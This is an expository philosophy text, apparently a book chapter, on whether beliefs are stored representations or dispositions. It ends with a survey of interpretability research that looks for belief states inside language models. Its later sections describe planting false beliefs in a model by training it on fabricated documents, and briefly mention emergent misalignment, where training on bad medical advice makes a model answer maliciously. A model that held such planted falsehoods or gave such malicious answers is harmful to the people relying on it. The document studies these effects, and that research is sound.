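Fodor's argument from causation begins with the fact that one thought can cause another that follows from it. Suppose Ruth's belief box contains these two sentences:

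1. IF THE BOARD SHOWS A PLATFORM, THE 8.52 IS RUNNING
2. THE BOARD SHOWS A PLATFORM

A machine that understands nothing about trains can follow the rule "if you find a sentence of the form IF X, Y and also find X, add Y". It only has to check that two strings of symbols have the same shape. If it finds IF X, THE 8.52 IS RUNNING and also finds X, it will add THE 8.52 IS RUNNING, which must be true if the other two sentences are. Logicians had shown that much good reasoning depends only on form, and Turing had shown that machines can carry out formal procedures. Together, these results showed at least one way a purely physical thing could reason, something Descartes couldn't imagine.

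Fodor also argued from the unlimited number of thoughts a person can have. You have probably never read that there is a lake of melted gold on the dark side of the moon, but you understand it at once. A finite brain can't store every thought it might have, but it can store parts and rules for combining them. With 1,000 names and 100 relations, for example, it can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million thoughts of the form "a loves b" or "a is taller than b", using only 1,100 symbols. If it can also put "Ruth believes that" in front of any sentence, there is no longest thought and so no limit to how many it can form.

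The thoughts people can have are also systematically related. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to ask for coffee in Turkish but say nothing else, whereas nobody knows her native language like that. If thoughts have parts, we should expect them to be related in this way, because the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different order. Block's look-up machine is like an enormous phrase book, and its design would allow it to contain one of these sentences without the other.

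These arguments make it likely that people have representations with parts they can rearrange, but they don't show that each belief is stored as a separate sentence until the person needs it.

### Many signs and one sentence

Fodor's view gives a simple answer to part of the generality problem. Each of the many signs of the train's arrival can cause Ruth's brain to put THE 8.52 HAS ARRIVED in her belief box. The signs share this effect inside her, and the effect leads her to pick up her bag.

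Which signs have this effect depends on what else is in the box. For example, a text from a friend puts the sentence in the box only if the box already contains MY FRIEND IS ON THE 8.52.

The sentence is about the 8.52 because of what its parts mean and how they fit together, as in the definition of truth that Suppes borrowed from Tarski. Proponents of the theory usually just assume that some account of what the parts mean will work. One proposal is that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. But Karl once took a fox for a dog, and if foxes in poor light reliably cause his symbol DOG, then on this proposal DOG would mean "dog or fox in poor light", and he would never be mistaken.

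Fodor suggested a way round this in 1987. He proposed that foxes cause Karl's DOG only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if foxes never did. This seems to pick out dogs, although philosophers disagree about whether it works in general. It also isn't clear why foxes would stop causing DOG if dogs did, unless DOG already means dog. So the inner sentence explains how Ruth gets from many signs to one action better than it explains why the sentence is about her train.

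### Zebras in overcoats

People presumably believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, even before they consider the question. Dennett used this example, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss in *Against dispositionalism* (2017), to argue that people have many beliefs that have never occurred to them. It is unlikely that people have a separate mental sentence stored for each of these beliefs.

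*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) describes Fodor's reply. Before anyone knew chemistry, people used the word "water" for various impure liquids, but it was the H₂O in them that quenched thirst. Similarly, Fodor thought, we say that people "believe" many things they have never represented, but an attribution explains behaviour only in the core cases, where a representation produces the behaviour. The other cases are derivative. For example, you could work out that zebras don't wear overcoats from what you have stored about zebras, and we call that a belief too.

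Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists could test which beliefs people have stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than 127. If she has stored the first belief and has to infer the second, she should take longer to judge the second, other things being equal. They acknowledge that other things often aren't equal, because remembering an old password may take longer than working out whether there have been more atoms or more presidents called Bush. So a single reaction time proves little about what someone has stored, but a pattern of them might be useful evidence.

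Egan raised a further difficulty in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), which is how a belief that someone hasn't stored can affect what they do. If Ruth first infers the belief, Fodor can answer that it is then an explicit representation. But if she saw a zebra in an overcoat, she would be surprised at once, and the natural explanation seems to be that she believes zebras don't wear overcoats. Perhaps she has stored only a picture of a zebra, and the overcoat doesn't fit it. Fodor would then have to say that the natural explanation isn't quite right.

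A stored sentence may not be enough for a belief, either. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes Mrs T, who had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 and often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

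Stich asks us to suppose that Mrs T's illness erased sentences from her memory, leaving MCKINLEY WAS ASSASSINATED almost alone. If the others were restored, this sentence would work as before. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated. A representationalist could reply that having a belief also requires understanding the concepts in it, and that Mrs T had lost the concept of an assassination. But then whether a stored sentence counts as a belief depends on what else the person can do with it.

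### The program that got its queen out early

In Dennett's other example, a programmer complained of a rival chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know if you were playing against the program, but nothing in it represented the queen coming out early.

Chandler reports an explanation of how this could happen, by the philosopher Robert Cummins. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first and also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game, its less valuable pieces can rarely attack anything, so the second preference often leads it to bring out a more valuable piece, and the queen appears early. Neither preference is about the queen or the stage of the game.

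Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He treated getting the queen out early as part of how the program chooses moves, not as something it believes. Chandler thinks it is more accurate to say the program has a tacit *desire* to get its queen out, because its design has the function of bringing this about. That depends on whether anyone designed it to do so. If the programmers chose the two preferences for other reasons and didn't expect this result, getting the queen out early isn't a function of the program.

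We can tell the two sorts of program apart by starting a game from a position in which a knight can attack something on the second move. The program with Cummins's two preferences should use the knight and leave its queen where it is, whereas a program with a stored instruction to get its queen out would do so anyway. So an explicit representation would make a difference that an opponent could discover without reading the code. But in ordinary games both programs bring their queens out early, and the programmer's remark is equally good advice about either. The remark is false of the first program only if it was meant to describe the mechanism.

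### Seventeen facts in one network

An attribution that fits a system without matching any of its parts is no great worry if it happens only occasionally. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon asked what would follow if all our beliefs were like this. (This Ramsey is not the one who measured belief with bets.)

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that folk psychology takes beliefs to be separate states that have content and cause actions and other beliefs. Inspector Clouseau, for example, knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show him that the butler is lying. We assume that he may have used his belief about the hotel,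 his belief about the train or both, and that there is usually a fact about which he used, just as there is usually a fact about why Ruth took her umbrella. We also assume that people can lose one belief at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Ramsey and his co-authors then built a small neural network in which it is hard to find anything like this. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and each hidden or output unit also has a number called a bias. If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network has (16 × 4) + 4 = 68 weights and five biases.

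The network learned to classify sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. Ten were true and six were false. Each had a code of sixteen digits. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111, so the input for "Dogs have fur" was 1100001100001111. A standard training procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data.

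It is hard to say where in the network the information that dogs have fur is stored, because the codes for the propositions overlap. The first two input units are on for all sixteen propositions, and the thirteenth is on for ten of them, including "Dogs have fur", "Fish have fins" and "Cats have fleas". Changing the weight on a connection from one of these units to improve one answer will therefore usually affect several others. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that every answer depends on many weights, and that each weight helps to store many propositions.

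They trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In older computer models of memory, each proposition is stored separately, so a programmer could add this one without changing the rest. The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks had the information that dogs have fur, but the theory of such networks could describe no shared feature that identified them as having it.

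Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, then nothing in us is what folk psychology takes a belief to be, and there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works this way. Anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the argument and conclude that it doesn't. Churchland, by contrast, had expected beliefs to disappear from science, but had no working model to point to.

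We could look for the beliefs in the network's activity. When it receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and another proposition produces a different set. But the network has only one pattern of activity at a time, while you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. We could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the Clouseau case, because the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so we can't say that one of them was at work and another wasn't.

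Egan's reply is the strongest. She grants that folk psychology takes beliefs to be separate causes, but denies that a cause has to be a separate part. Information spread over many weights can still affect what the network does. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists can treat as a single cause even if biochemists have no use for the complicated structure that makes it up. The example is a poor one, since biochemists had known since the 1950s that the haemoglobin in sickle-cell anaemia differs from the normal kind by one amino acid. A loudspeaker is a better example. When it plays a violin and a drum together, its cone makes a single movement, and no part of the cone belongs to the drum. The drum can still be what woke the baby, and we could check by filtering it out and playing the recording again.

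We could test Clouseau in the same way if we could make him forget about the hotel and nothing else. Egan cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel that allows this. It stores its information in a distributed way, but someone can still add or delete a single item. So the questions that Ramsey and colleagues call senseless do make sense for at least some networks. They themselves conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code in which each proposition was separate after all. (Researchers now look for such codes in language models with probes.)

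Egan goes further and says that folk psychology makes no claim about how the brain realises beliefs. That seems too strong. If no possible change to Clouseau's brain could separate what he knows about the hotel from what he knows about the train, it is hard to see what would make it true that he relied on his knowledge about the hotel.

### The stereotype of a beer believer

If believing that dogs have fur is only being disposed to act and think in certain ways, it doesn't matter where the information is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed Ryle's view along these lines in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000; revised version published 2002).

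He begins with character traits. A hot-tempered person is apt to respond angrily to small provocations, to get frustrated quickly and to take a long time to calm down after a quarrel. To be hot-tempered is just to fit this description well enough, and nobody supposes that there must also be a hot temper stored somewhere. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a *dispositional stereotype*, and he thinks that each belief has one. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes:

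- behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering beer to a thirsty guest;
- phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised to find no beer there;
- cognitive dispositions, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house.

Someone who has all of these dispositions believes that there is beer in the fridge, and someone who has none of them doesn't. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. For someone who has only some of them, the answer depends on how many she has, how central they are and why we are asking.

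The stereotypes allow for excuses. Joe may know that he has beer and not offer any because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel argues that this doesn't make the account as hard to refute as Skinner feared, because we can check an excuse against the rest of the pattern. If Joe is only being stingy, he should still be surprised to find the beer gone, and he should fetch one when his guest leaves. If he doesn't know about the beer, he should fail to do many of these other things too.

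Like Ryle's patterns, the stereotypes mention what people want, so they don't provide the definition that Chisholm asked for. Schwitzgebel instead offers a way of dealing with people who only partly fit a stereotype. One of his examples is a mother who says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana. She is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she might well tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about whether she believes that he smokes it.

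### Which representation sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) raises three problems for representationalists. The problem of tacit belief is how to determine which of a huge number of nearly equivalent representations someone has actually stored. The problem of indiscrete belief concerns gradual changes and cases like the suspicious mother. The third problem, causal specification, is the most original.

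Cynthia is on the couch. She decides that she wants a beer, gets up and goes to the fridge. If a representation of where the beer is helped to cause this, which one was it? It might have been any of these:

- There's beer in the fridge.
- There's beer in the door of the fridge.
- There are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge.
- There's probably beer where my roommate usually puts it.

Suppose the candidates vary in nine independent ways, such as how precisely they give the brand, the number of bottles, the shelf and how sure Cynthia is. With ten possibilities for each, there are 10⁹, or a billion, candidates. Cynthia would agree with any of them, apparently without working anything out. If that means she has stored them all, some definite selection of them must have been active when she stood up, perhaps exactly one, exactly 37 or exactly 814,406. Leaving out the empty one, there are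 2^1,000,000,000 − 1 possible selections, a number with about 300 million digits.

Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to look for the one right description of a belief. If someone says that Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, we shouldn't scan her brain and reply, "Wrong! She believed there was Lucky Lager in the door." He compares this to asking for the one sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War. Some descriptions are better than others, but we have no reason to think that exactly one is right.

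A representationalist could say that Cynthia has a single detailed representation, something like a map of the kitchen with the beer marked on it, and that all the sentences are rough descriptions of it. Schwitzgebel has several replies. A map containing a triangle implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because she has the map. If the map contains a hidden contradiction, then by ordinary logic it implies everything, which Cynthia doesn't believe. She also couldn't attend to the whole map at once, and if only part of it is active when she gets up, the representationalist must again say which part. Finally, she knows about the ketchup next to the beer and that the kitchen table came from Ikea, so it is unclear where one map stops and another begins.

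I think the better reply is to deny that she has stored a billion representations.

Cynthia may have stored only a few of these beliefs and can infer the rest so fast that she doesn't notice, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say about the planets. Which of the few was active is then an ordinary question for psychologists, even if it is hard to answer. The scan also wouldn't show that the first explanation was wrong. If Cynthia has stored that there is Lucky Lager in the door, and she knows that lager is beer, then she also believes there is beer in the fridge.

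That deals with the billion, but the representation that caused Cynthia to go to the fridge may not match the words we use to explain her trip. Our explanation is then true because she has something in her head from which she can quickly infer "there's beer in the fridge", and a dispositionalist could say almost the same.

### A dull task and a dollar

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalists leave too much unexplained. Ryle's brittle glass breaks only when something hits it, and they argue that Cynthia's disposition to fetch beer likewise can't make her get up unless something happens in her mind, such as a representation becoming active. If representations alone cause her behavior, they see no reason to deny that beliefs involve them.

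Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can also explain the suspicious mother. People may store beliefs in separate groups, or fragments, and use different ones on different occasions. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could go on believing all three as long as he didn't bring them together. The mother may likewise have stored both the belief that her son smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't, and use one when she talks and the other when she sees his eyes. To a dispositionalist she is simply a mixed case. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, there is more to discover about her, such as which situations bring out which belief.

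They mainly argue that psychologists have found regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs, and that representations best explain these regularities. One of their examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, all the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. With twenty students in each group, the average rating was +1.35 for those paid $1, −0.05 for those paid $20, and −0.45 for those who hadn't had to lie.

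If rewards made people like whatever they were doing, the students with $20 should have enjoyed the tasks most. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the result to a conflict between beliefs. Twenty dollars was a good reason to tell a small lie, but one dollar wasn't. A student who believes that he is a good person and that he lied for no good reason feels uncomfortable. He can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe that the tasks were fun, which would mean he hadn't lied.

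This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't require inner sentences. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested in 1967 that the students worked out their opinions from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would: "I said it was fun, and nobody paid me much to say so, so I must have liked it." Later evidence that people in this position do feel discomfort favours Festinger's explanation, though Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions of this kind. The regularity itself may also be less dependable than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assumed. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a related experiment in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students free to refuse didn't change their minds more than those with little choice.

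Another of their experiments is about inference, and it bears more directly on whether beliefs have parts. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. People should respond this way if they are following the rule that lets them infer Y from "if X, then Y" and X, since an 8 doesn't imply a 3. If the sentence had merely linked the two numbers in their minds, we might expect the effect to work in both directions. But a link could also run mainly forwards, from the number they read first to the one they read second. Testing whether "There is an 8 if there is a 3" has the same effect would help to distinguish these explanations.

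Schwitzgebel can accept much of this. He claims that having the belief consists in having the dispositions, whatever produces them. He doesn't deny that some mechanism explains Cynthia's behaviour, or that it may involve representations. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he also allows scientists, rather than common sense, to list the dispositions that go with a belief. If people reliably feel uncomfortable about evidence against what they believe, the disposition to feel that discomfort can go on the list.

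Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that a list of dispositions doesn't explain anything, and that if representations explain the regularities about belief, then beliefs *are* relations to representations. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow. A runner's heart and lungs explain her ability to run a six-minute mile, but the ability doesn't consist in them. We need a further reason to think that "believes" attributes an internal state, as "has a stomach ulcer" does.

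Ordinary judgements about particular cases don't support the view that beliefs are stored sentences. In Stich's story, Mrs T had the sentence about McKinley without the dispositions, and people say that she didn't have the belief. People also credit you with the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats because you had the right dispositions, even though you probably hadn't stored the sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that any representationalism that takes the evidence seriously "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", but this doesn't trouble them much, because they would rather follow the science. That is reasonable for a psychological theory, but it makes their view more a proposal about what psychologists should mean by "belief" than a theory of what people are saying when they attribute beliefs.

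In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists announced that they had found the very structure that someone has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

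## Looking for beliefs inside language models, 2022–2026

Nobody can yet search a living brain for the structure that would change Schwitzgebel's mind. Language models are much easier to search, because researchers can record every number inside a model, change some of them and run the model on the same sentence again.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists and carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the final list, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers that change with the text *activations*. The *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next. Most language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017.

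### Mud on Ruth's shoes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a well-known example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the activations alone, without access to the moves. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

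So the activations contain the position on the board, but the model may not use it. A detective could learn from the mud on Ruth's shoes which way she walked to the station, but Ruth doesn't use the mud to find her way. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output, much as Stich suggested covering a line on the screen inside the skull.

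### Zero, one, random

The clearest case of an expectation inside a network involves a machine that prints 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and then repeats the cycle. The machine is in state A before the fixed 0, B before the fixed 1, and C before the random digit. Ruth starts reading partway through, so she doesn't know which state it is in. To predict the digits as well as possible, she should keep a probability for each state and update all three after each digit.

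Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example and call her three probabilities a belief state. If she sees the digit *x*, her new probability for state *j* is

*p*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*).

Here *p*(*i*) is her old probability for state *i*, and P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that a machine in state *i* prints *x* and moves to state *j*. P(*x*) is how likely she thought *x* was, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

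She starts with a probability of ⅓ for each state, and the first digit is 1. A machine in A couldn't have printed it. A machine in B would certainly have printed it and moved to C, which contributes ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ to C. A machine in C would have printed it half the time and moved to A, which contributes ⅓ × ½ = ⅙ to A. Dividing each by their sum, ½, gives her new probabilities of ⅓ for A, 0 for B and ⅔ for C.

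The next digit is 0. A machine in A would certainly have printed it and moved to B (⅓ × 1 = ⅓), and a machine in C would have printed it half the time and moved to A (⅔ × ½ = ⅓). The total is ⅔, so she now gives A and B a probability of ½ each and has ruled out C.

Many histories lead to the same belief state. If Ruth sees 11, 010, or any longer series that ends in either of these, she can be certain that the machine is in A. These histories can differ in length and in their last digit, but they give her the same expectations about everything that follows. The update rule takes them all to the same probabilities, so in this small version of the generality problem we can say exactly what the histories have in common.

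A belief state also contains more than a prediction of the next digit. Whether she has just seen 10 or 01, Ruth thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. But the digit after next has a ¾ chance of being 1 if she has seen 10, and no chance if she has seen 01.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in processes like this one. The training data didn't include the hidden states. In one process, called Mess3, no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to work out the probabilities of the hidden states exactly. Plotted as points in a triangle, the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear probe that turned the network's 64 activations into three probabilities produced nearly the same fractal.

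The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states, pairing each with the wrong history, the pattern disappeared. They also tried a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network's internal states contained information that was useful only for predicting later symbols.

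*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, as building up these belief states. Shai and colleagues hadn't tested whether their networks updated beliefs in this way, or whether changing the states would change the predictions.

### A good reading of the wrong thing

Some of this success may be due to the probe rather than to what the network learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. On the easiest process, a probe recovered the belief states from a trained network with an average error of 0.029. The error was 0.032 with an untrained network, and 0.027 with only the last four symbols and no network. Even a network with random weights passes on information about recent symbols,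 which in this case were nearly enough to work out the belief state. But in the experiments by Shai and colleagues, the fit improved with training, so this can't be the whole explanation of their result.

In *Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested whether the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3 uses its belief states. They could read the belief states almost perfectly with an ordinary linear probe. But when they changed the activations along the probe's directions to move the network from one belief state to another, its predictions hardly changed.

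An ordinary probe gives each independent direction in the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the belief state divided by its variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2. Its weight is 2/4 = 0.5. Another has a variance of only 0.0001 but happens to have a covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, twenty times as large, even if the network doesn't use that direction. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance had 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight.

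Adding a constant to the variance before dividing remedies this. With a constant of 0.1, the two weights become about 0.49 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of constants and chose the one that worked best for changing predictions. Their probe read the belief states less accurately than the ordinary one, with a mean squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001. But when they used it to change the belief state, the predictions moved mostly as the theory required, and the error in the predictions fell from 0.21 to 0.002.

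So this network contains an expectation that is also an internal state. Researchers can locate it before the network makes its next prediction, and changing it changes what the network predicts. To train the probe, they needed to know the correct belief states in advance, just as a neuroscientist would need to know when Jones was expecting his aunt.

### From digits to the world

This is still far from a belief about the world. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different machines could produce the same stream of symbols. Nothing in the symbols the network is trained on identifies which machine produced them, so it is hard to see how its internal state could be about one machine rather than another. At most the state seems to be about the symbols to come, whereas Ruth expects a train and not just the sights and sounds of one.

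It is also unclear how much of this carries over to models trained on ordinary text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's language model Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn at random around some average. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions had roughly the right average and spread. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions soon centred on the new average, but they were too spread out for about 300 tokens.

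The activations for different averages lay along a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed the activations in a straight line from the state for 300 towards the state for 700, the predictions became much too spread out on the way. The spread stayed closer to what it should be when they followed the curve. This is good evidence that the model, which had no special training for the task, uses the state, although the state is still only an expectation about numbers in a list.

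Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short texts while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction usually stayed the same for about twenty tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A smaller transformer was trained on the texts alone. A probe on its activations identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of how the texts were generated. A network trained on texts in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven did nearly as well, at 52 per cent, so most of the success came from recognising the direction from the text rather than from learning how it tended to change. Jerpelea didn't test whether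 altering the smaller transformer's activations would change its predictions.

Researchers did not build a hidden variable into the text of novels and newspapers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether large models keep similar states for things like the topic of a conversation or the role of a word in a sentence. It also warns that a group of internal features can form the expected shape by accident, without encoding any mixture of possibilities.

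### Four requirements

A different line of research looks for something more like an ordinary belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. Ramsey's method of measuring belief needs someone who chooses between prizes, but a language model can't collect a prize and may not want one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside, and say that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements:

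- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually mark truths as true and falsehoods as false.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its mark.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
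- **Use.** The model should use the state in the way that a believer uses a belief when it produces its output.

These criteria resemble McCarthy's for judging a machine's beliefs, but they apply to an internal state rather than to an observer's list of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many theories of belief require no internal representation. They also say that the uniformity criterion is partly for our convenience. If a model tracked the truth differently for every subject, it might have beliefs in some sense, but they would be very hard for us to read.

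In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes did well on new statements of the same sort, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. The probes may have learned to recognise something like whether words go well together, and "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together just as well in "Paris is not the capital of France".

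In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a probe to give coherent answers without labelling any statements as true or false. It was also unreliable on negations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that properties other than truth also give coherent answers. For example, answers based on whether most Westerners believe a statement may be nearly as coherent.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with larger models. When they altered the activations that seemed to encode truth, the models' judgements of statements changed, which is some evidence that the models use those activations. But the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences, so it was doubtful that the models encoded truth in a uniform way. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger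 and colleagues have since found two directions. One tracks truth in general and works for new topics, and the other depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

This solves much of the problem with negation. A harder problem is that researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and these are mostly things nearly everybody accepts. Such tests can't easily distinguish what the model takes to be true from what is true, or from what most people say. One way to separate them is to teach a model something false.

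### Teaching a model a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on documents written by another model, such as news articles or textbook passages, that all took the same false claim for granted. They then tested how deeply the trained model believed the claim by checking whether it stood by the claim when challenged, whether it reasoned from the claim in answering other questions, and whether probes scored the claim as they would a true one. The implanted claims often behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile.

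It mattered most that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, and much less whether they were realistic or came from an apparently trustworthy source. If the model believes the claim, it didn't form that belief by weighing testimony carefully, although repetition also makes people more likely to believe a claim.

A claim in the prompt has less effect on a model than one learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as if it had learned them from documents. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the same facts, but the model gave in when someone argued with it. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact resisted argument better.

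These results fit the four requirements fairly well for claims that aren't too outlandish. The model's answers are consistent with one another, and the probe results often match its behaviour. But the same training produced both the high probe score and the answers' resistance to change, so the match between them doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Playing Darwin

A language model asked to play Charles Darwin will say things that Darwin might have said, including some that we now know to be false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model playing a character also comes to represent such statements as true. They used fifteen characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous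 aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

They used several methods to make Llama 3.3 take on a character. The lightest was a prompt describing the character, such as Darwin, and the model then identified itself as that character every time they asked. They also trained it on 300 answers written in character. In a more thorough method, Open Character Training, they gave the model a short statement of the character's outlook, trained it to prefer answers that fitted the statement, and then trained it on descriptions of itself in the character's voice. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Training on narrow material like this can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

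The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled it so that the average falsehood scored 0 and the average truth scored 1. They also made the model assert each falsehood, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Training of Llama 3.3 | Rise in probe score of falsehoods | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
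|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the training on 300 answers, the model spoke convincingly as its character, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs as soon as someone questioned them, often while staying in character. It still stood by 65 per cent of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it seems mostly to have been playing a part. Open Character Training went further, and models trained this way were also much more likely to deny modern facts that the character couldn't have known.

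The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because its probe score is for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while its other two figures are for a wider mixture of claims. So we can't conclude much from the model with Open Character Training being the most stubborn even though its probe score rose less than half as much.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and one of their results suggests that it does. After the training on 300 answers, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43, nearly halfway to truth, but they had already scored 0.38 before it. A claim about the aether sounds more like physics than an absurd claim does, which may explain the score before training.

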